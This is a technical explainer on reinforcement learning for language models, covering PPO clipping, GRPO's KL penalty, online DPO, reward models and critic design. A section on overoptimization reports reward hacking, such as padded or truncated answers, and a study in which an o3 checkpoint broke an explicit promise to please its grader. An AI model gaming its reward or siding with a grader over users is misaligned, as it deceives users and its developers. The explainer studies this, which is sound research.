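$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big].$$

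$A_t$ is the advantage, and the clip function sets any ratio outside $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$ to the nearest endpoint. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token from response A and a token from a wrong response behave as follows.

| Ratio | Objective at advantage 0.63 | Gradient | Objective at advantage −0.25 | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.315 | raises the token | −0.20 | none |
| 1.0 | 0.63 | raises the token | −0.25 | lowers the token |
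| 1.5 | 0.756 | none | −0.375 | lowers the token |

The objective stops growing once a token with positive advantage is 20% more likely than it was at sampling, or a token with negative advantage is 20% less likely. The minimum in the formula preserves the gradient when the policy has moved in the wrong direction, so a token with positive advantage that has become less likely still gets the full gradient to raise its probability.

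A token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60% before its gradient vanishes, but one with a probability of 1% can only reach 1.2%, so rare tokens become more likely only slowly. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sets the upper and lower limits on this change separately (*Reasoning Curriculum*, 2025). *AgentMath* (2025) uses a higher upper limit so that the policy can learn low-probability tokens that matter in complex reasoning.

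Clipping doesn't strictly limit how much a token's probability can change. All tokens share the same weights, so updates to other tokens can push a ratio past 1.2. The limit also resets with each batch, so ten consecutive batches that each raise a token's probability by 20% could multiply it by about six. Clipping therefore controls how fast the policy moves, leaving the KL penalty to control its distance from the reference.

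*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Removing it averaged −0.39 because of a very low score on one task. Replacing it with a KL penalty towards the sampling policy averaged 0.74 at best. Those policies were tiny networks, trained for many passes over each batch. Clipping has much less effect when a developer takes few steps per batch. It had no effect in *DeepSeekMath*, which made a single update after each round of sampling, so all the probability ratios were exactly 1. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) also assumes a single update, which lets it drop clipping from its analysis. Online DPO has no clipping, and in its original form it also takes one step per batch.

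### Where GRPO puts the KL penalty

GRPO keeps the clipped objective but takes the KL penalty out of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* subtracts it directly from the objective, so that the advantages depend only on the judge's scores. It estimates the penalty at each token from $u_t$, the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one:

$$u_t - 1 - \log u_t.$$

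GRPO's per-token KL estimate is never negative, unlike the plain log-ratio. It is 0.19 for a token that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and 0.31 for one that is half as likely. Both estimates average to the same divergence over samples from the policy.

They don't give the same gradient, however. A penalty inside the reward acts as a fixed number, and the policy learns to avoid responses that incur it. A penalty inside the loss works through its own derivative, and the software ignores the effect of the weights on which responses come up. For the plain log-ratio, that derivative averages to zero, so placing it in the loss adds noise and no restraint. For GRPO's estimate, the average at each token is

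$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[u_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = -\sum \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

where the sum runs over possible next tokens. This is the divergence with the two policies swapped. It weighs most heavily on a policy that has stopped producing things the reference would write, whereas the original objective mainly discourages things the reference would not write.

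*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with all four combinations of estimate (the plain log-ratio or GRPO's) and placement (in the reward or in the loss). PPO's version, the plain log-ratio in the reward, was the only one with an unbiased gradient, and it trained stably. GRPO's version, which puts its estimate in the loss, was biased but stable. The plain log-ratio in the loss was unstable, and GRPO's estimate in the reward made training collapse. Unbiased gradients also led to better models, on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. All runs used the same critic-free baseline, so the differences come from the penalty, not from the choice between PPO and GRPO.

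Many recent recipes avoid the question by omitting the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites successful large-scale runs of both PPO and GRPO-style training without one, and *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* omit it to encourage exploration. These recipes are mostly for reasoning tasks with answer checkers. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end. But those models were trained from scratch, and the KL term measured drift from the policy that had sampled the batch, which made its role closer to that of clipping.

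Online DPO can't drop the penalty, because its loss is defined by the policy's probabilities relative to the reference model's. Setting $\beta$ to zero would make the whole gradient zero.

### What a ranking discards

Suppose a judge scores four responses to one prompt at 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.0, so the mean is 0.45. The table compares the advantages, which are the scores minus this mean, with the pushes that online DPO gives when the margin between the implicit rewards is zero.

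| Score | Mean-centred advantage | Online DPO, 0.9 against 0.8 | Online DPO, 0.9 against 0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5β | 0.5β |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −0.5β | not in the pair |
| 0.1 | −0.35 | not in the pair | not in the pair |
| 0.0 | −0.45 | not in the pair | −0.5β |

The two good responses have similar advantages, far above those of the two bad ones. By contrast, Online DPO pushes as hard to separate 0.9 from 0.8 as to separate 0.9 from 0.0. The 0.8 response becomes less likely, despite being well above average, because it was paired with a slightly better one.

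Noisy labels would restore some information about the size of the score gap. If the winner were sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, the 0.9 response would beat the 0.8 response 52% of the time and the 0.0 response 71% of the time. Over many comparisons, the wins and losses in the close pair would nearly cancel, so the average push would be about eight times as strong for the wide gap. Developers using a reward model usually lose this information because they always mark the higher-scoring response as the winner.

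How much information a ranking loses depends on where the scores come from. If a score is the share of unit tests that a program passes, the small gap between 0.8 and 0.9 is useful information, and the ranking discards it. When a checker returns only 1 or 0, ranking a right answer above a wrong one keeps all the information in their scores.

A reward model, however, learns from comparisons, so developers have better evidence for the order of its scores than for the distances between them. Cubing the four scores leaves their order unchanged but gives 0.73, 0.51, 0.00 and 0.00. The second response's advantage falls from 0.35 to 0.20, while the first's barely changes. One absurd score does more harm. If the judge gives the top response 5, the mean rises to about 1.5 and the good response with 0.8 gets a negative advantage. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation shrinks the advantages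 but doesn't change their signs. Online DPO would still make the overrated response the winner, but the size of the error would not affect the update.

The overall scale of the scores also matters in PPO, although it doesn't affect a ranking. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, apart from the size of the step.

Developers can recover some of the magnitude by pairing the best response with the worst or by skipping pairs with nearly equal scores. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a judge that gives only verdicts, so they showed it each pair in both orders and discarded pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out. This should remove many close calls, but each remaining pair still counts in full regardless of the difference in quality.

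Another approach is to put the scores into the loss. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) trains the policy so that the gap between two responses' implicit rewards matches the gap between the judge's scores. With $\beta = 0.1$ and unscaled scores, a pair scored 0.9 and 0.8 has a target margin of 0.1, which the policy reaches when the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of 2.7. For a pair scored 0.9 and 0.0, the factor is about 8,100. This restores graded information, along with any errors in the judge's scale.

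*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains without pairs. It multiplies the policy's probability of each candidate by an exponential of that candidate's score, rescales the results, and trains the policy to match them. If the four candidates start out equally likely and the exponent is the score, the targets are 36%, 33%, 16% and 15%. In a first test on a 410-million-parameter model, this method ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. Both results are close to chance, and DPO did not have the reward model. Zhang and colleagues say that PPO or GRPO with the same reward model would be a fairer comparison.

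### When a separate reward model wins in theory

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines when learning a reward first helps. It compares DPO with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here means fitting a reward model to preference pairs and then optimizing the KL-regularized objective against it. The paper first assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, so any difference must come from the limits of the models. A model is misspecified if no setting of its weights gives the right answer. Each policy is judged by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

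| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can reach the optimum** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it, RLHF may fall short |
| **Policy cannot reach the optimum** | RLHF finds the best available policy, DPO may fall short | Either can win |

When a policy can't reach the optimum, RLHF minimizes the reward lost, whereas DPO optimizes the fit to the preferences, which can lose more reward. Shi and colleagues prove that sampling online does not always close this gap by constructing a case where online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampler designed to bring its gradient close to that of the true objective. If the reward and policy models are both misspecified and can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

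The argument for DPO in the top right cell of the table depends on where the labels come from. In this theory, both DPO and online DPO learn from true preferences. In practice, most online DPO runs take their labels from a learned reward model or a language model. Errors in that model affect online DPO just as they affect PPO. Online DPO keeps the advantage only if its fresh labels are better than those from the reward model that PPO would use.

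Shi and colleagues tested the predictions by training GPT-2 Large on safety preferences, using another model as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. Online DPO won when they gave RLHF a weak reward model and left the policy unrestricted. It also won when both the reward model and the policy were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. With a perfect reward and an unrestricted policy, online DPO fell further behind RLHF as they raised the scale of the rewards from 0.4 to 4. The theory predicts this, because the DPO gradient approximates the true one well only when rewards are small or the policy already fits them closely. The models are small, and the experiments confirm the direction of the effects more than their magnitude.

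The other half of the theory concerns limited data. Suppose the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ possible features. In a task with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues show that a reward model fitted with a sparse estimator can reach an error of about $k \log d / n$ after $n$ comparisons, while no estimator of the DPO policy can do better than about $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the DPO bound is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. The policy has to choose the first token before the second is generated, so its target depends on every continuation the reference policy might produce, which makes it complicated even when the reward is simple. The proof covers only two-token responses and relies on an estimator built for sparse problems. When Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model was also more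 accurate than DPO's implicit one, particularly with less data.

Online DPO largely removes this sample gap if a reward model labels the pairs. The human comparisons are used to train the reward model, which can then label any number of new pairs. The gap still matters to a developer who has people label each new pair instead of training a reward model.

### Judging can be easier than generating

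Training a separate reward model and optimizing against it helps in practice, even though the reward model learns from the same comparisons as offline DPO and sampling adds no information about what people want. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that using a reward model makes no difference if optimization is exact and the reward model and policy can express the same rewards. With a reference policy, the proof also assumes that the policy can represent the optimum.

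Their explanation is that good summaries are easier to recognize than to write. A simple reward function may be enough to recognize them, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. Once training has found such a function, the search only has to cover policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO has to search through all policies.

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss in every experiment. In the online runs, a reward model ranked 25 fresh responses to each prompt, and the top and bottom responses formed the pair. The value they attribute to reinforcement learning therefore comes from a separate judge and fresh samples, and online DPO has both. Their argument is not a reason to prefer PPO or GRPO to online DPO.

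The online runs led by 10 to 12 points in win rate, and the lead stayed roughly constant as the preference data shrank. Extra gradient steps did not explain this lead, because offline DPO took just as many. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the online result, which counts against the idea that more samples make the optimization easier. Swamy and colleagues then removed the difference in difficulty between judging and writing summaries in two ways. Online training gained about one point at most when the model had to write two-word summaries, and nothing when the reward was the overlap with a human-written summary.

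Both results are consistent with the explanation, but neither confirms it. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind. A reward model without access to the human-written summary can't measure overlap with it, so a bad reward model would produce the same failure. The effect of the judge's size is also unclear. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several responses about as well as larger ones. Raychev and colleagues found that judges larger than a 4B policy did improve its creative writing. The findings may differ because creative writing is harder to judge than a summary of a Reddit post.

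### Optimizing against the judge's faults

All three methods are open to reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard way to measure its effects in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. When optimization goes too far, the gold score falls even as the proxy score rises.

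Raychev and colleagues report the most detailed recent measurements for online DPO. Their gold judge was a 32B model trained on pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels. One of their proxies, a 4B judge that reasons before giving a verdict, agreed with the gold judge on 83.2% of held-out pairs. A 4B policy trained against this proxy reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then it rated below a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, which had agreed with the gold judge only 60% of the time.

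Proxies that gave a verdict without reasoning were less accurate on held-out pairs but mostly better for training. At 4B, the policy's rating peaked at 961, and this kind of judge led to a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories therefore poorly predicted how reliable a judge would remain under optimization. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain, because the gold judge also answers without reasoning and was trained by the same method, so similar proxies may share its preferences. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

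Other evidence on DPO is mixed. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* reports that its fully online version was prone to reward hacking, and that a few rounds of offline training were much less so. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found no consistent sign of hacking after repeated rounds of DPO against one reward model. It tested mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness, which would not show whether the policy had learned to write longer or more flattering answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimization even without fresh samples, in models of 1B to 6.9B parameters trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC.

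Recent reports on GRPO and its variants mostly describe single failures. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the reward depended only on the final label, and explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a DAPO run in which responses grew much longer and rewards dropped sharply near step 24,000. The policy then settled on nine-token responses that gave the label in the required format without any reasoning, and rewards recovered. In both cases, the checkers scored the labels correctly but gave no reward for an explanation.

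Learned reward models tend to favor longer responses, and a metric can do so too. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), the policy listed more and more emotion words because each one was another chance to match the reference answer. *AffectGPT-RL* therefore multiplied the reward by a length penalty. Every such correction changes the update in PPO and GRPO, but in online DPO it changes the update only if it changes which response wins. For example, lowering a padded response's reward from 0.9 to 0.85 still leaves it ahead of a concise one at 0.8.

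No published experiment seems to have trained online DPO, PPO and GRPO against the same imperfect judge and compared the loss in true quality at equal distance from the reference policy. Judging from the arithmetic above, PPO and GRPO may suffer more from a few wildly inflated scores, and online DPO more from small but consistent biases that decide close pairs, but this is a guess. A KL penalty limits the damage with all three methods but, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, does not correct the judge's errors.

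Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses addresses the cause of over-optimization. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with GRPO, mixing in 10% of older data each time. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization shrank with each round of retraining, though the improvements levelled off after three rounds.

A policy can exploit a judge without representing it, simply because padded answers kept winning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to act on its beliefs about the grader. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other's claimed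 that it rewards honesty. In the test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise.

A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they had said that it rewards honesty. An earlier checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose during the run. Højmark and colleagues studied one lineage of models and did not compare training algorithms. Online DPO also reinforces whatever its judge prefers, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to avoid this problem.

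## The critic in PPO

A baseline of 0.25 suits the multiplication problem before the policy has written anything. Once a response contains the correct partial products, the policy will probably reach 408, so the baseline should be higher. PPO's critic adjusts the baseline by predicting the final reward from the unfinished response.

According to *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026), the critic is usually a copy of the language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. Lambert counts it as PPO's fourth model, after the policy, the reward model and the reference policy. Developers have to train it alongside the policy.

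### What the critic learns to predict

Given the prompt and the tokens written so far, the critic estimates

$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y) \mid x, y_{<t} \,\big],$$

the average reward if the current policy finished the response from this point many times over. A reward model's score for a text doesn't depend on the policy, but this average does. As the policy gets better at multiplication, the right prediction for the same opening rises, and the critic has to keep up. (With a KL penalty in the reward, the critic predicts the reward minus the penalties still to come. The numbers below leave the penalty out.)

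In its simplest form, the training loss is the squared distance between each prediction and the reward that the response finally got:

$$\mathcal{L}_V(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\big(V_\phi(x, y_{<t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's weights. Every position in response A has a target of 1, and every position in B, C and D has a target of 0. All four start from the same prompt, and the squared error there is smallest at the average of the four targets, 0.25. The critic can therefore learn a probability from outcomes that are only ever 0 or 1. Some developers treat the task as classification instead, as *Start Classifying* (2026) proposes. Venkatraman and colleagues did so too, and saw a small improvement over squared error in early experiments.

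### Generalized advantage estimation

Suppose the critic predicts 0.25 before A's first step, 0.30 before the second and 0.90 before the third. The first step, splitting 24 into 20 + 4, is slightly better than the policy's average opening, and the second, computing the products correctly, makes success likely.

The simplest advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction, which gives the three steps 0.75, 0.70 and 0.10. Here the critic is only a baseline. The opening step gets the most credit although it did not determine the outcome, but the same step gets −0.25 in each of B, C and D, so its four advantages add up to zero. The second step gets 0.70 in A and −0.30 in the others, where the policy wrote something different, so averaging does not remove the difference between right and wrong products.

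The predictions can also supply credit for individual tokens, because they show how much each step changed the prospects of a right answer. The change at token $t$, known as the temporal-difference residual, is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t}),$$

where $r_t$ is zero until the last token and the prediction after the last token counts as zero. For A the changes are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.10, and most of the credit goes to the decisive step. Using the critic's own later predictions in place of the observed reward in this way is called bootstrapping.

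Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed on simulated walking robots, covers both calculations and everything between them:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The original formula also discounts later rewards, but developers of language models usually turn this off. At $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change counts. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus the current prediction.

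| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A low λ reduces noise in the advantage estimate. At λ = 1, the opening step's advantage is 0.75 or −0.25 depending on what the policy writes later, while at λ = 0 it is always 0.05.

The drawback is that errors in the critic now reach the policy. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.20 before step three, even though the products are correct. At λ = 0, the decisive step gets 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so PPO makes the right multiplication less likely. The easy addition after it gets 0.80. More samples don't help, because the step gets −0.10 every time the policy generates it, until the critic improves. At λ = 1, the decisive step still gets 0.70. The error inflates the addition's advantage from 0.10 to 0.80, but a poor baseline only adds noise, which averages out.

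Schulman and colleagues show that a λ below 1 biases the gradient only when the critic is inaccurate. They consider bias a worse problem than noise, which more samples can reduce, because a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution however many samples are used.

The same error can also affect the critic's other predictions. Many implementations train the critic on a bootstrapped target, which is its old prediction plus the GAE advantage. At λ = 0, the target for the prediction before step two would be 0.20, the mistaken prediction for the next position, even though the response received a reward of 1.

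### Why many open projects dropped the critic

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source community "largely abandoned critics" after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO. According to the paper, developers said that dropping the critic saved memory and simplified the code, and that critics' value estimates were unreliable. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that a critic essentially doubles the memory needed for training, but they kept one in the method behind GLM-5.2.

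PPO also has to train the critic, which has its own settings. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports PPO runs on a Hunyuan model in which larger batches shrank the policy's gradient, while the critic's gradient stayed about the same size and was much noisier. A batch size that suits the policy may not suit the critic.

At the start of training, the critic has not yet learned to predict rewards. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, measured this with explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant, and negative for worse ones. They started the critic as a copy of a 4B policy and trained it for ten steps before updating the policy. Its explained variance was then about −3 on mathematics and −5 on problems that the policy solved with a Python tool, and it reached zero at roughly steps 30 and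 36, respectively. GRPO was 11 points more accurate on mathematics at step 200 but less than two points ahead at step 500, by which time the critic-based method had a small lead on tool use.

Long responses cause more trouble for the critic. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32B model on competition mathematics with ordinary PPO, and its responses became shorter and less accurate. They trace this to two common habits, one of which was to start the critic as a copy of the reward model. The reward model had learned to score complete responses and gave low scores to unfinished ones, so the critic's predictions were too low near the start of a response and rose towards the end. Each rise counts as a positive advantage, and GAE adds later rises to the advantage of earlier tokens, so the earliest tokens got the largest bonus. The policy learned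 to favour what comes early in a response and stopped producing long chains of reasoning.

The other habit was setting λ to 0.95, a value inherited from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. The weight of an outcome reward is multiplied by λ for every token back from the end, so a hundred tokens back it is only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$. The training signal for early tokens in a long response therefore comes almost entirely from the critic's value estimates for slightly later tokens.

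Even a trained critic may divide credit poorly within a response. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) stopped responses partway, had the policy finish each one several times, and compared the share of correct answers with the critic's prediction. The chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring steps while the predictions hardly moved. The predictions distinguished good responses from bad ones, but didn't show where they had gone right or wrong. If the critic predicted 0.48 throughout A, the advantages at λ = 1 would be 0.52 for every step, as uniform as GRPO's. At λ = 0 they would be 0, 0 and 0.52, so all the credit would go to the final addition.

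Li and colleagues give two causes for this flatness. Neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so training on every token repeats almost the same update many times. Flat predictions also tend to lower the loss on any single response, since all its positions have the same target. On A, predictions of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.90 have an average squared error of 0.354, and predicting their mean, 0.483, at every step lowers it to 0.267. This second cause can't be the whole explanation, because a critic that predicted 0.483 at the start of A would have to predict it at the start of B, C and D too, and the loss there would rise by more than it fell on A. With enough data, the true values still give the lowest loss. The second cause presumably matters because real responses seldom repeat, and the critic sees most unfinished responses only once.

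One proposed remedy is to apply the critic's loss at only three well-separated tokens in each response. This reduced the critic's prediction error by 36% when measured 30% of the way through a response, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%. It also produced better policies at both the 4B and 8B model sizes.

### Pretraining and the choice of λ

Yuan and colleagues repaired PPO with two changes in Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). In the first, they freeze the policy, sample responses from it, and train the critic on the final rewards until its predictions settle. The loss falls quickly while the critic learns the range of the rewards, then slowly as it learns which tokens help. Training the critic this way for 100 steps worked better than for 50 or 150.

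The critic and the policy also use separate values of λ. The critic trains with λ = 1, so its target is always the real reward, while the policy uses a lower value to limit noise. Accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was 41.9% with λ = 0.99 for the policy and 29.4% with λ = 1, so some bootstrapping helped even on long responses.

A fixed λ below 1 still gives the final reward less and less weight as responses grow. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made λ depend on the length $L$ of the response. The weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \ldots$ in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is roughly the number of later tokens that count. Setting this equal to a fixed share α of the response gives

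$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

At the first token, the weight on the final reward is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length.

| Setting | λ at 1,000 tokens | λ at 10,000 tokens | Weight of the final reward at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | practically 0 |
| α = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.000000002 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 |
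| α = 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 |

*VAPO* used α = 0.05, which still leaves the first tokens almost entirely dependent on the critic. The real reward has a weight of 5% or more for only about the last 15% of a response. That is a large improvement on a fixed λ of 0.95, under which the reward has that weight for only the last 58 tokens. Later developers have relied on the critic less. Hou and colleagues, for example, chose α = 1.5.

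The two projects trained models of the same size, and both tested the effect of removing each repair. Their AIME 2024 scores are as follows.

| | VC-PPO | VAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Without critic pretraining | not reported | 11 |
| Without separate values of λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| Without length-adaptive λ | not used | 45 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Critic-free comparison | 35.8 (GRPO) | 50 (DAPO) |

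The columns aren't comparable because the VC-PPO runs had a shorter limit on response length. Within each column, pretraining and separate values of λ account for most of the recovery. The lead over DAPO comes only partly from the critic. *VAPO* also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers, and its score fell to 54 without this extra loss. It also sampled 16 responses to each prompt, so it needed the extra computation of both a critic and groups. With one response per prompt, it scored 55.

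### Best Practice Critic Optimization

In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) aim to make a critic reliable enough to train on one response per prompt. They developed their recipe, BPCO, on a deliberately easy set of 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5B model could already solve. A sound method should bring the training reward close to 100% on these problems, so a lower reward suggests a fault in the optimization. They changed one part of the method at a time and tracked AIME 2025 scores to check for overfitting.

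In the test, ordinary PPO's training reward collapsed even at λ = 1, where the critic can't bias the policy. Divergence PPO (DPPO) fixed this by replacing PPO's clipping rule with one that limits the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the relative change. With a limit of 0.1, for example, a token's probability could rise from 1% to 11% or from 50% to 60%. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, so Qi and colleagues kept that setting as a stress test for the critic.

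The critic's raw output $z$ can be any number, although the average of rewards between 0 and 1 must lie in that range. If the critic predicted 1.3 before A's last step, the correct addition would get an advantage of −0.30. BPCO confines the prediction to the known range of the reward with

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\Big(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\Big).$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, an output of 0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.75 and 10 becomes 0.97. This change alone stabilized training at λ = 0.99.

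Training the critic on the final reward, as in VC-PPO, made learning faster and steadier. It also showed that explained variance can be a misleading measure of the critic. With bootstrapped targets, explained variance had risen almost to 1 while the policy was still unstable, because the targets contained the critic's own earlier predictions and the critic could score well by matching them.

BPCO then drops advantage normalization, a common step in PPO software that subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the policy is right 99% of the time and the critic predicts 0.99. A right answer then has an advantage of 0.01 and a wrong one −0.99. The standard deviation is about 0.1, so normalizing makes both advantages about ten times larger. This keeps updates large when they should shrink as the policy improves. Subtracting the mean can also turn a small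 positive advantage negative. In the small test, raw advantages reached a similar training reward and maintained AIME performance better.

Qi and colleagues set the policy's λ with the length-adaptive formula, using α = 0.4. With λ fixed at 0.99, the policy fitted the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on AIME later declined. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The adaptive formula was the best compromise.

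They then trained the 1.5B model on 40,300 problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens, and compared BPCO with two other methods. The first was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, with 16 responses per prompt. The second used a critic with separate values of λ and the length-adaptive formula, but with unbounded predictions and normalized advantages. All the runs used DPPO and the same number of responses per iteration. BPCO outperformed both methods on the training problems and on AIME 2025. When Qi and colleagues undid BPCO's changes one at a time, removing the bound on predictions clearly hurt performance, while restoring normalization hurt it only slightly.

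They repeated the comparison on two models that have 30 billion parameters but use about 3 billion for each token. BPCO beat Dr. GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B and matched it on the base version of that model. With the older critic recipe, Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped improving after about 100 steps. On open-ended prompts, where a language model graded the responses against a rubric, BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

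These results show that a critic can replace the group, but not that it uses fewer resources, because Qi and colleagues matched the number of responses without counting the critic's extra computing and memory. With one response per prompt, BPCO also trained on 16 times as many different problems in each iteration, and some of its lead may come from that variety. *VAPO*, however, found that 16 responses per prompt on fewer prompts worked better. The evidence covers only mathematics and rubrics, and the bound on predictions requires a known range of rewards.

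### Critics that see the answer

The critic is discarded after training, so it can use information the policy will never have. If it is given the correct answer, 408, it can detect that response B is heading for a wrong one, 398, without doing the multiplication. Developers call a critic with this extra information a privileged critic.

Some extra information would distort the policy gradient if the critic had it. If the critic knew A's final reward, it would predict 1 at every step, all the advantages would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from its correct answer. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, extra information is safe if it is independent of the policy's next token, given what the policy has already written. A reference answer meets this condition, as do the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, but the rest of the response being judged does not.

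Qi and colleagues tried giving the critic reference answers, official solutions or rubrics as an optional part of BPCO. In the small test, a critic with the reference answer learned faster, but accuracy on AIME peaked earlier and then declined. On the 40,300 problems, giving the critic the answer improved both training and AIME accuracy. Official solutions helped modestly, although only about 7,300 problems had one. On the rubric task, giving the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

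In *Le Critique*, a fuller study of the idea, Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4B models in four settings and compared the group's average reward, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic as baselines. The privileged critic saw the reference answer in the two settings with short reasoning puzzles and the solved grid in Sudoku. In the fourth setting, predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, it saw the other three responses in the group and their rewards. Training reward was highest with the privileged critic in all four settings. Its largest gain over the ordinary critic was in Sudoku, where judging a move without the solution means solving much of the puzzle.

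All these runs used λ = 1, so the critic affected the policy only by providing a better baseline. In a separate test on the short puzzles, a λ of about 0.99989 gave clearly higher rewards than 1, with and without privileged information. With that value, the final reward has a weight of 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token response. A search over round values such as 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would miss it. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's comparison included only 0.95 and 1 for long responses.

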